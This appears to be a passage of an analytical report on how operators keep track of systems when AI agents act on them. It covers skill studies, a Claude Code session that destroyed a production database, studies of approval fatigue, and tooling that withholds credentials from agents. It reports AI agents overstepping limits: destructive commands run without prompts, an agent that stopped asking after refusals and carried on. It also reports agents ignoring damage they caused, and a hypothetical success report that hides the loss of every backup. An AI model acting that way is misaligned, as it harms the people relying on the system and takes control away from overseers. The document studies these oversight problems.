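Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same review cites a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help harmed later unaided performance, especially among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.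 Access to AI may therefore matter less than whether people still do the thinking, though people chose how to use it in these comparisons too.

### Repairing an application after the AI is gone

A quiz is only a rough guide to how someone would cope with a takeover. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, came closer by having people repair an application they had just built. The participants were 78 novices, either students or recent graduates of short programming courses. They had up to ninety minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses, and Sankaranarayanan assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

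- **By hand.** They could read documentation but not use AI.
- **Unrestricted AI.** They could insert the model's code with one click.
- **AI with explanations.** Before inserting code, they had to explain why it worked, and a second model judged whether the explanation was good enough.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and secretly introduced a bug. The application showed a student as enrolled in a course, but the course could vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had thirty minutes to find and fix the bug.

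| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements completed | 42 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Time spent writing or understanding code | 88 minutes | 19 minutes | 36 minutes |
| People who fixed the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

People with unrestricted AI built far more but were much worse at repairing the code. Requiring people to explain the code removed most of the difference in repair. The group that had to explain the code had not written it either, but repaired it almost as often as the group that had, which suggests that people may not have to do the work themselves.

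The comparison with manual work isn't entirely fair, because people who had built less than half of the application had less code to search. The group that gave explanations also spent about twice as long thinking about the code as the unrestricted group, so the extra time may have helped as much as the explaining. Among the 26 people with unrestricted AI, the six who fixed the bug asked an average of 4.2 questions about the code, compared with 0.4 for those who failed.

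Sankaranarayanan uses "epistemic debt" for the gap between what a system does and what its developer understands, and calculates it as

*E* = *U* − *C*

where *U* is the application's average score on automated tests and *C* is the percentage of people who fixed the bug. For the unrestricted group, this gives 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3. It is hard to say what the 69.3 measures, because the formula subtracts a percentage of people from a percentage of tests. The repair rates are clearer by themselves.

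This trial resembles operations work in one respect, because participants had to find a change nobody had told them about. But the change was hidden from all three groups, and all of them could find it by reading the code on their screens. Success depended on knowing how the application was meant to work and being able to debug it, not on remembering what an agent had done.

None of these trials directly measured awareness of system state after delegated commands. Shen and Tamkin asked people about a software library, and Sankaranarayanan had people repair code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares developers' perceived and actual understanding of the agent's implementation after they work with either Claude Code or an experimental assistant. These experiments are indirect evidence about the engineer whose backups moved to another volume. They suggest that people take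 in less when AI does the thinking, but they don't show how much the engineer would know about the server.

### Routine incidents as practice

On-call engineers respond when a running service fails, so they need to know its state more than most developers do. Agents can now read the alerts, form a theory about the cause and sometimes apply the fix. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026), a former LinkedIn reliability engineer who now works at the incident-management company Rootly, welcomes this but worries about the consequences.

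Kalache makes Bainbridge's argument about routine incidents, which give engineers a safe way to learn how their systems behave and fail. Kalache predicts that as agents take over routine incidents, the average time to resolve an incident will fall, but complex incidents will take much longer.

The average time to resolve an incident can fall even as complex incidents take longer, because complex incidents are rare. Suppose a team has 100 incidents a year. Ninety-five are routine and take 30 minutes each, and five are complex and take four hours each, so the average is about 41 minutes. If an agent cuts the routine ones to five minutes but the complex ones now take eight hours, the average falls to about 29 minutes. A manager who looked only at the average would see an improvement and miss that complex incidents now take twice as long.

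Kalache gives no data to support the prediction, and it would be difficult to test. If an agent resolves the easier incidents, those left for people will be harder on average and take longer, even if the engineers are as capable as before. A rise in the time people spend on each incident would therefore not show that they knew the system less well. A better test would give the same simulated outage to engineers who normally rely on an agent and to comparable engineers who don't.

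Kalache recommends practising on simulated incidents, and says that watching an agent or hearing its explanations is no substitute. Rootly helped produce such simulations, so this advice is not impartial. Sankaranarayanan's results suggest that explanation can help a fair amount, at least when people have to produce it themselves. But his participants repaired their code within minutes of building it, whereas an on-call engineer may have to handle a problem for the first time in a year.

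Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, focuses more on how engineers find out what is happening during an incident than on practice. He adapts a sequence that the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described for opaque technology in critical work. A new tool brings new abilities, and other people come to expect more. It also brings complications, which its users learn to work around. Their workarounds hide the complications from everyone else, so the system appears to run smoothly until something happens that the workarounds can't handle.

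In Allspaw's example, an on-call engineer asks an agent to summarise the logs. The summary leaves out an odd detail that a veteran would have spotted. Experienced engineers learn to cross-check, which they can do because they already know the system well. Newer colleagues, who have always had the agent, start from its diagnosis. The agent becomes "a *de facto* proxy between the engineer and the actual system ...", which nobody designed it to be. Eventually a summary omits an important signal, an engineer applies the wrong fix, and the company concludes that the engineer should have checked.

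Allspaw made up this case to show how the pattern might unfold, so it is not evidence of how often it does. But it adds to Kalache's argument by illustrating how a team can have good results for years because a few experienced people are checking the agent's work, even though nobody planned or budgeted for it. If those people leave, the agent's performance may look much worse although the agent has not changed.

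### The deletion of a production database

A real incident shows how a skilled operator can lose track of a system while watching an agent change it. Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the infrastructure behind its course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The account below comes mainly from his own post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026), with some details from a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

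Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, but this record can be wrong. If the file is empty, Terraform acts as if nothing exists yet. The `plan` command lists the changes Terraform would make, `apply` makes them, and `destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file.

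1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website and decided to add it to the existing Terraform setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping the two separate, but he overruled it.
2. He had recently changed computers. He believed that the state file was in shared online storage, but it was on the old machine. On the new one, Terraform had no record of the course platform.
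3. Claude ran `plan` and then `apply`. Grigorev expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. Claude was running without permission prompts, so it had already started creating them while he was taking this in. He stopped it, and found out about the missing file.
4. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates it had just created. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, including the real state file, and pointed Claude to the archive.
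5. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
6. Claude had trouble deleting some of the duplicates one at a time, and proposed to run `destroy` instead. Since Terraform had created the duplicates, it seemed logical to have Terraform remove them, and Grigorev let it go ahead.
7. The state file now listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform.

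Grigorev realised something was wrong when the website stopped loading. The automatic backups had disappeared with the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. He paid for a higher level of support from Amazon, whose staff found a copy he could not see. He had the database back about 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) attributed the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That explains how the trouble began, but Grigorev had found the mistake an hour before the deletion. He teaches Terraform and knew exactly what `destroy` does, but at the decisive moment he did not know which state file was in the folder. His understanding of the current state had been right a few minutes earlier, before the agent changed one file.

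He could also have prevented the deletion. He wrote in his post that he did not stop the command, and in the interview he said he had agreed that it made sense. Either way, he knew about the command beforehand but lacked the one fact that would have given him a reason to refuse it.

### What running the commands would have changed

Grigorev told Rootly that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run `destroy`. This is plausible, because he would have had to choose where to unpack the archive and would have known what he had put there. People are good at explaining afterwards how they would have avoided a mistake, but his explanation depends on a simple step that he didn't perform.

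Taking over only at the end would probably have been less useful. If Claude had unpacked the archive and Grigorev had then typed `destroy` himself, Terraform would normally have listed what it was about to delete and waited for confirmation, a step that automatic approval had turned off. The list would have given him another chance to notice the mistake. But Terraform had just been trying to build the whole platform a second time, so a list of networks, load balancers and a database might have looked much like the duplicates he wanted to remove. He would have had to recognise the identifiers of the originals or wonder why the list was so long. He most needed to run, or at least see, the earlier command that unpacked the archive, even though it looked harmless.

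Other parts of the incident would have gone much the same way if he had run the commands himself. He was already wrong about where the state file was before the agent did anything, and `plan` would have produced the same long list. He would have had time to read it before running `apply`, but a permission prompt would also have given him that time. Typing the command would not have corrected his mental model either, because he did not know that deleting the database would delete its backups.

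A single incident can't show whether agents make such deletions more common. People also delete the wrong database by hand, as the operator in Barrett and colleagues' study did with the backups. Grigorev's case is useful because he described what he believed at each step, which most incident reports leave out.

Afterwards, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. An agent may generate a plan, but he reviews it and runs the commands himself. He moved the state file to shared storage, so that changing computers can no longer leave Terraform with an empty record. He also turned on deletion protection, began keeping backups that Terraform does not control, and set up a nightly test that restores the database from its latest backup and checks that it works.

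In the later interview he emphasized limiting what an agent can access more than he had before, but said he did not want to go back to doing everything manually because agents save so much time. The second website now has its own Terraform project, as Claude had originally suggested. He kept both websites in the same Amazon account because a separate one seemed like too much work for one person. He admitted that he is probably still overconfident about Terraform.

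## Approving an agent's commands

Grigorev now runs his own Terraform commands, but most operators who want some control over what an agent does approve its commands instead. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked users to approve or reject individual actions. A permission prompt lets the operator stop a harmful command, and it is often the only time during a job when they see what the agent is doing.

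### What the prompt leaves out

Suppose nobody noticed when the database server's second volume filled up and the nightly backups began to fail. Eight days later, an agent finds the full volume and asks to run one command:

`./prune-backups.sh`

The prompt shows this command, perhaps with a short description such as "Remove old backups". The engineer can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and tell the agent not to ask about similar commands again. A colleague wrote the script for the end-of-quarter clear-out, and it deletes every backup more than seven days old. That normally leaves a week of backups, but it leaves none if backups have failed for the past eight days.

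To judge the request, the engineer has to know what the script deletes, when a backup last succeeded, and whether anyone still needs the old ones. The prompt contains none of this. The engineer could learn the first by opening the script and the second by listing the backup directory. An engineer who did both would discover that the backups were failing and would refuse the request. One who read only the prompt would probably approve it, since removing old backups is sensible when a disk is full.

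If the engineer approves, they may see only a report that says "Second volume back to 74 percent." The figure is correct and looks like a success, but the server has no backups left.

Real commands can be just as opaque. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses `make clean && make`, which normally deletes compiled files and rebuilds the program. In one of the paper's two example projects the command deletes only the compiled files, but in the other it deletes the source code and its history, because a file called the Makefile defines "clean" differently. Someone who sees only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

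Longer commands show more but are harder to read. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the agent added error checks and a search to confirm the result. The longest command it wrote in their tests had 330 characters.

Sometimes the information missing from an approval request is in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. To see the problem, the approver has to remember the restriction and know how the agent made the file.

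### Why approval is passive

Kaber and Endsley classify accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as passive information processing. With the request to delete old backups, for example, the approver only has to look for a reason to object, and can fail to find one without knowing much about the system.

An engineer clearing the volume without an agent would have to decide which backups to keep. Most people would list them first and notice the date of the newest one.

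The engineer could approve commands more actively, for example by predicting that the script will leave seven files, approving it, and then counting them. But the approval prompt doesn't require this extra work, and people usually delegate to save work.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent and argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving by reflex.

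That may be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. If 99 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them, and someone who reads nothing approves 100 percent. More generally, let *h* be the share of commands that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful commands that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless commands that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is then

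*A* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *c*)

With *h* at 1 percent and *f* at zero, a reviewer who catches every harmful command approves 99 percent of all commands. A reviewer who catches only 13.6 percent of the harmful ones approves about 99.9 percent. This large difference in vigilance changes the approval rate by less than a percentage point, so a few cautious rejections of harmless commands could easily hide it.

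The rise from 93 to 97 percent is similarly ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run individual commands. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one only to add something to it. Still, users are unlikely to reject so many plans without reading them.

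The August post also reports how often people avoid the prompts altogether. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### A planted dangerous command

Measuring vigilance requires knowing which commands were harmful. For the August post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, supposedly for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

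The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, so readers can calculate how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
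| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both human review and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, so human review added very little in this test.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. This is the best evidence of approval fatigue in either post. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

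Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The post does not list the planted commands, which makes it hard to judge how obvious the danger was. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer might read more carefully with a production database at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

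Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

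Reviewers did much better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers to judge twelve requests, half of them malicious.

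| Experiment | Reviewers who saw an ordinary prompt for every action | Requests they should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6 percent |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6 percent |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45 percent |

People may check more carefully when bad requests are common, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that this was the reason. For instance, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole session took about eleven minutes. An operator's day is closer to Anthropic's test in that both have many harmless requests and an occasional bad one.

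Yan's participants also reported feeling highly in control, however the agent handled permissions. Those who wrote their own standing rules in advance felt no less in control than those who approved every action, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour.

### Prompts that people skip or can't judge

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports described agents damaging or leaking files, or flaws that could let them do so. The researchers judged user review to be a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command. Some reports fall into both groups.

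In most of these cases, therefore, people saw no prompt, rather than misreading one. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts, because a user who faces hundreds in a session has a strong reason to turn them off. That is plausible, but the reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't file reports when they prevent a disaster by rejecting a command.

The agents often failed to notice the damage. In 68 percent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Users noticed immediately in 83 percent of the cases where their awareness was known. This figure is probably too high because the reports, like the Reddit complaints, leave out damage that nobody found.

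Practitioners describe the same problem from their side. For Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one description of how they handled requests:

| What respondents said they did | Share |
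|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7 percent |
| Skimmed them | 33.6 percent |
| Checked which file the request named | 31.8 percent |
| Focused on the command or title | 25.2 percent |
| Approved by default | 20.6 percent |

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

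About 77 percent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. Focusing on these requests is sensible if the only aim is to prevent damage. It works less well for keeping track of a system, because an expected and apparently harmless command can change something that matters later, as moving the backups did.

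These accounts are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think respondents probably understated how careless they had become. About 73 percent of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 63 percent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

### Approval at its best

An operator can review an agent's plan, answer a few prompts about actions with serious consequences, and see what each command would do before deciding. A fair assessment of approval considers these methods as well as how people respond after dozens of prompts.

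Reviewing a plan lets the operator change the approach before the agent acts. An engineer who reads "move the backups to the second volume" may ask how long the space there will last, and the agent can include the answer in a revised plan. Reviewing one plan also takes less attention than answering six prompts. But a plan doesn't record what the commands did, although some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated it as if it did.

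Operators have much more reason to read approval prompts if they see them only for grave actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which ten are harmful. If it asks about all of them, only 1 percent of the prompts should be refused. If an automated check instead forwards only the commands it classifies as dangerous, the operator would see about nine harmful commands and four harmless ones, so most of the prompts should be refused. This estimate uses the 89 percent detection rate from the planted-command test and the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' ordinary use. It is only a rough illustration because the two rates come from different datasets.

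A person can also contribute knowledge that the check lacks. The check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Wang and colleagues argue that the text sometimes cannot settle what the user agreed to, because only the user knows what they meant. For example, "Free some space" does not settle whether the agent may delete the previous release, but a short question to the engineer would.

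Anthropic accepts that the check is worse than careful human review. The earlier post calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and both posts still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

The most promising improvement is to show the approver a command's effects. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, each of whom used one of four kinds of prompt. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total.

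| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 percent | 57.1 percent | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3 percent | 67.9 percent | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5 percent | 76.7 percent | 38.6 seconds |
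| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2 percent | 81.7 percent | 33.2 seconds |

For the auditor's file, the last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of summarising the effect is less certain, because with 20 people per group the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People who saw the summary also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than people with the short description (85.8 against 91.7 percent). They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe.

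Better prompts also take longer to read. Fifty decisions take about 14 minutes at 16.3 seconds each and nearly 28 minutes at 33.2 seconds each. An operator is unlikely to accept the longer time for every command, so detailed prompts probably work only if they are rare.

Running a command on a copy first can reveal some of its effects. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated container, records which files it changed and which connections it tried to make, and gives a short report to an automated approver. If the approver rejects the command, the system restores the container to its earlier state. They tested the system on 102 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, each paired with a harmless task that used an identical command. With the report, the approver blocked the command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks and 1.0 percent of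 the harmless ones. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless ones.

No people took part in that test, but a person who reads only the command lacks the same information. The method is limited on a live server because restoring a container can't undo a message sent to another machine, and few teams can copy a whole production system for every command.

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, instead holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. The user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and then keeps or discards the changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed a person 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. The user could therefore answer fewer questions and still get a better account of what had happened to the files. YoloFS covers only the file system, not services or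 network settings.

An approval prompt for `./prune-backups.sh` could state the command's effect: "Deletes 130 GB of backups. None will remain." Almost anyone would refuse, then ask why there were no recent backups. An approver who read that prompt would know more about the server than someone who ran the script without opening it. Approval can therefore keep people informed if the prompt includes the right facts and they read it.

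The difficulty is choosing which facts to report. The reports that Wu and colleagues generated were about 99 percent smaller than the raw records because they kept only what mattered for security. When the agent first moved the backups, such a report would have listed the moved files and the new link. It might well have left out that the second volume had space for only fourteen more nights of backups, because no rule forbids filling a disk to 86 percent.

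### Blocking harm and staying informed

Approval is meant to stop harmful commands and, less explicitly, to let the operator know what the agent is doing. Discussions of approval fatigue usually concern stopping harmful commands. An automated check can take over much of that, and may already do it better than a person who has stopped reading the commands, but it doesn't keep the operator informed.

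All six commands in the original clean-up were reasonable, so even a perfect check would have allowed them without interrupting the engineer. The engineer would still have returned to the one-line report and known nothing about the link or the second volume. Operators learn most of what they need to know about a system from commands that nobody should block.

Blocking a command may not keep the operator informed either. According to Anthropic, when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. If it continues, the operator may not hear about the blocked command or its replacement. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests by hand, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner could not tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits they had intended.

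Removing prompts also removes whatever people learned by skimming them. Someone who glances at the file name in each request has a rough idea of where the agent is working. This loss is probably small for a person deep into a long session, since testers noticed so few of the planted commands by that stage. It would be larger for an engineer who gets six prompts in an afternoon and reads them.

The operator may also have more changes to keep up with. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes for review. These users may have been more productive anyway, but the company gives increased output as one reason to use auto mode.

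An operator could also know the system's state very well by watching a live record of an agent's commands, even without the power to stop them. For actions that are easy to undo, that might be more useful than a veto. In the survey, 58 percent of respondents wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done, compared with 56 percent who wanted finer control over permissions.

Experiments on approval have so far mostly studied whether people veto commands. Hossain and colleagues did measure comprehension, but as part of the approval task rather than days later, when an operator might need the knowledge to repair something. Nobody has shown how much of a well-designed prompt an approver remembers after that long.

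Some practitioners already make an exception for the changes that worry them most. One interviewee would be extremely careful about letting an agent install drivers or change system settings, and would probably do either by hand.

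## Having the human run the commands

An engineer can run the changes by hand and still leave most of the work to an agent. The agent runs read-only commands to work out what is wrong and proposes a fix, and the engineer runs any command that changes something. On the database server, the agent would find the full disk, measure the directories and propose moving the 60 GB of backups to the second volume, and the engineer would run the move.

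### Composing, typing, pasting and pressing a button

Running a command can take a lot of thought or almost none. An engineer who composes the command knows the agent's diagnosis but still has to choose where the backups will go and whether to leave a link. An engineer who types out the agent's proposed command doesn't make those choices but still goes over every path and option. Pasting it requires only selecting the text and pressing Enter. An engineer who clicks a button in a web portal or runbook tool runs a prepared action under their own account, sometimes without being shown the command.

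| | Composing | Typing a proposed command | Pasting it | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the target and options | Yes | No | No | No |
| Goes over every part of the command | Yes | Yes | Only by choice | Often can't |
| Predicts the result | Almost has to | Only by choice | Only by choice | Only by choice |
| Sees the raw output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often only a status message |

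These entries are inferences from what each method requires. If Roberts and colleagues are right that memory for actions comes mainly from planning them, composing keeps most of the benefit and the other three methods keep little.

A laboratory experiment provided, by accident, some evidence about typing and pasting. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) had people learn Python, some of them with an AI model. During the experiment they noticed that the computers blocked copying and pasting, so they repeated it three weeks later with pasting enabled. People with the model then sent it 7.7 messages on average instead of 4.5, and nearly all the extra messages asked for solutions. They got through 1.7 more practice questions, but among people who had made the same progress, those who could paste answered 1.4 fewer questions correctly on the final test. The two effects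 roughly cancelled out, so overall learning did not change.

An engineer who pastes commands might similarly get through more of them but understand each one less. The comparison was exploratory, though, and most participants had never used Python. They could also paste questions into the model, so the difference doesn't come only from how they copied its answers.

In *Do Not Copy/Paste*, Olatunji, Djire and colleagues (2026) made pasting harder by having a model put invisible characters into its code. The code looked normal but often failed when pasted. In a pilot with 18 people, those who received this code rated their understanding at 4.5 and 4.0 out of 5 on two tasks, compared with 3.0 and 2.0 for those who received ordinary code. Everyone with ordinary code gave the highest possible rating for how directly they had copied it. The pilot did not test whether participants understood the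 code, and struggling with it may only have made them feel that they knew it better.

Invisible characters in commands would be a bad idea on a live server. If a directory name contained one, a command to move backups there might well succeed and leave them where no program would look for them.

### What current agents leave to people

Operations agents investigate faults in running systems and can repair some of them. The two largest cloud providers were cautious with their agents at first. In July 2025, Microsoft offered a read-only mode for its Azure SRE Agent, in which the agent inspected applications and advised people on what to do. Even in this mode, the agent sometimes had permission to make changes, because reading certain settings required it. In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advised customers to give its DevOps Agent read-only permissions.

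Both agents can now make changes. AWS's agent, which AWS has since renamed Ops Agent, gained this ability on 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to reverse it, and runs nothing until the operator approves. Microsoft's agent still starts with read-only access, according to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, and customers have to grant it permission to make changes. Customers can therefore limit either agent to proposing changes by withholding permission.

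Microsoft suggests that customers review the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let the agent act alone in the cases that people consistently approve. But a team that had stopped reading the proposals would also approve them consistently.

Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, has followed a similar path with a tool that connects AI models to Linux servers and is read-only by default. The first version had a fixed set of read-only tools. Red Hat found these too limiting, partly because administrators often have to restart a service or change a setting to find the cause of a fault. An optional feature now lets the model write its own commands. A second model checks them, and operators can require a person to approve any that change the system.

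Red Hat's own example supports only giving the agent more freedom to inspect the system. Users could not create files on a disk with 9.7 GB free, because the disk had run out of inodes, the records that Linux keeps for each file. The predefined tool for checking disk space did not report inodes, so the model ran a different, read-only command that did. A person could still have run the repair, which raised the limit on inodes.

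Deletion is the main action that the cloud providers still leave to people. Microsoft's agent never runs a delete command, and sends users to the web portal instead. According to AWS documentation quoted in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), AWS's agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves, because operators should do that with their own credentials. AWS also limits the agent to a list of supported operations. The agent could not restore a missing firewall rule for Takayama because that operation was not on the list, but it did repair a network route after Takayama approved the change.

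Some products include steps for a person to carry out in their plans. ServiceNow's *Execute Ansible automations for incidents* describes an agent that explains a manual step, waits while the person carries it out in another tool, and continues when the person selects "Step Completed". AWS added mitigation plans with manual steps in December 2026.

These bans prevent damage but do little to keep operators informed, since an agent that can't delete resources might still move the backups without saying where.

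### What running adds to approval

The clearest advantage is that the agent can be denied the credentials it would need to change the system. Approval protects a system only while the agent asks for it, and in most of the reports where Zhong and colleagues blamed poor review, the user had told the agent not to ask. Without those credentials, the agent can't change the system even if somebody turns off the prompts or writes an approval rule that is too broad.

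If the human is to run every command that changes the system, the agent's account must lack permission to make changes. Red Hat's tool connects to servers through the operator's own account, which may well have that permission, so the read-only mode depends on the tool's settings. When Microsoft's agent lacks permission for a command, it shows a "Grant permissions" button. If an administrator clicks it, the agent itself reruns the command using the administrator's access.

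Teams can get part of this protection without running anything by hand. According to Takayama, AWS gives its agent temporary credentials that cover only the operation the operator has just approved. AWS also describes a workflow where the operations agent writes a repair plan, a coding agent turns it into a proposed change to the configuration files, a developer approves the change, and a deployment system applies it. Neither agent has to change the live system directly, but the developer still only approves the change and may never see the system respond.

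Having the human run the commands also slows the work to a human pace. By the time Grigorev saw a hundred new resources in Terraform's plan instead of five or six, Claude had already started to create them. If he had been running the commands, nothing would have happened until he typed the next one.

The person sees the command's output before the agent does, which helps only if the command prints something useful. The command that moves the backups prints nothing. The agent could then use its read access to check the volumes and report only on the main disk, so the engineer would have run the important command without learning that the second volume was at 86 percent. To stay informed, the person running the commands also has to run the checks that follow a change.

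If the engineer is called away halfway through, the system stays as they left it. An agent waiting at a permission prompt also leaves that command unrun, so the difference is smaller than it seems. The difference matters when the agent can get around a refusal, as happened to the practitioner whose agent stopped asking and carried on.

### How running turns back into approving

Suppose the agent proposes correct commands for a month. At first the engineer reads each command and works out what it should do. Later they check only the first few words. Eventually they ask for all the commands in one block, paste it into the terminal, and paste the output back for the agent to interpret. By then they know no more than if they had approved the commands for the agent to run, and the process is slower.

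A person who pastes an agent's commands into a terminal can paste them into the wrong window, a risk that someone who only approves commands doesn't have. In return, withholding credentials from the agent gives some protection. But if the person always pastes the commands unread, the agent can do nearly as much harm as one that runs them itself.

In Anthropic's test, people caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which gives some reason to expect a similar decline when engineers paste commands. A team could slow this decline by having the agent leave out one part of the command, such as the directory the backups should move to. The engineer would then have to look at the volumes to fill it in. This would be irritating twenty times a day, so it suits only commands that are worth the trouble.

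### What it costs

The obvious drawback is the time it takes. *Execute Mitigations* gives the example of an investigation that takes five minutes and a repair that takes ten, because the engineer has to find the right page in the portal, confirm the change, wait and check the result. Microsoft made up the example to promote its agent, but the steps are realistic.

The agent also loses direct feedback. It can read logs and settings afterwards, but error messages appear in the engineer's terminal, and the engineer may paste back only the last few lines of a long one. The engineer may also have run the command in the wrong directory or as the wrong user, leaving the agent to explain an error that the command it proposed would not otherwise have caused. Some jobs take several attempts, and each now waits for the engineer to relay the result. If the agent could safely have made those attempts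 on a test server, the engineer is doing clerical work and learning little from it.

People also make slips. Two well-known outages in 2017 began with a command that an authorised engineer ran by hand.

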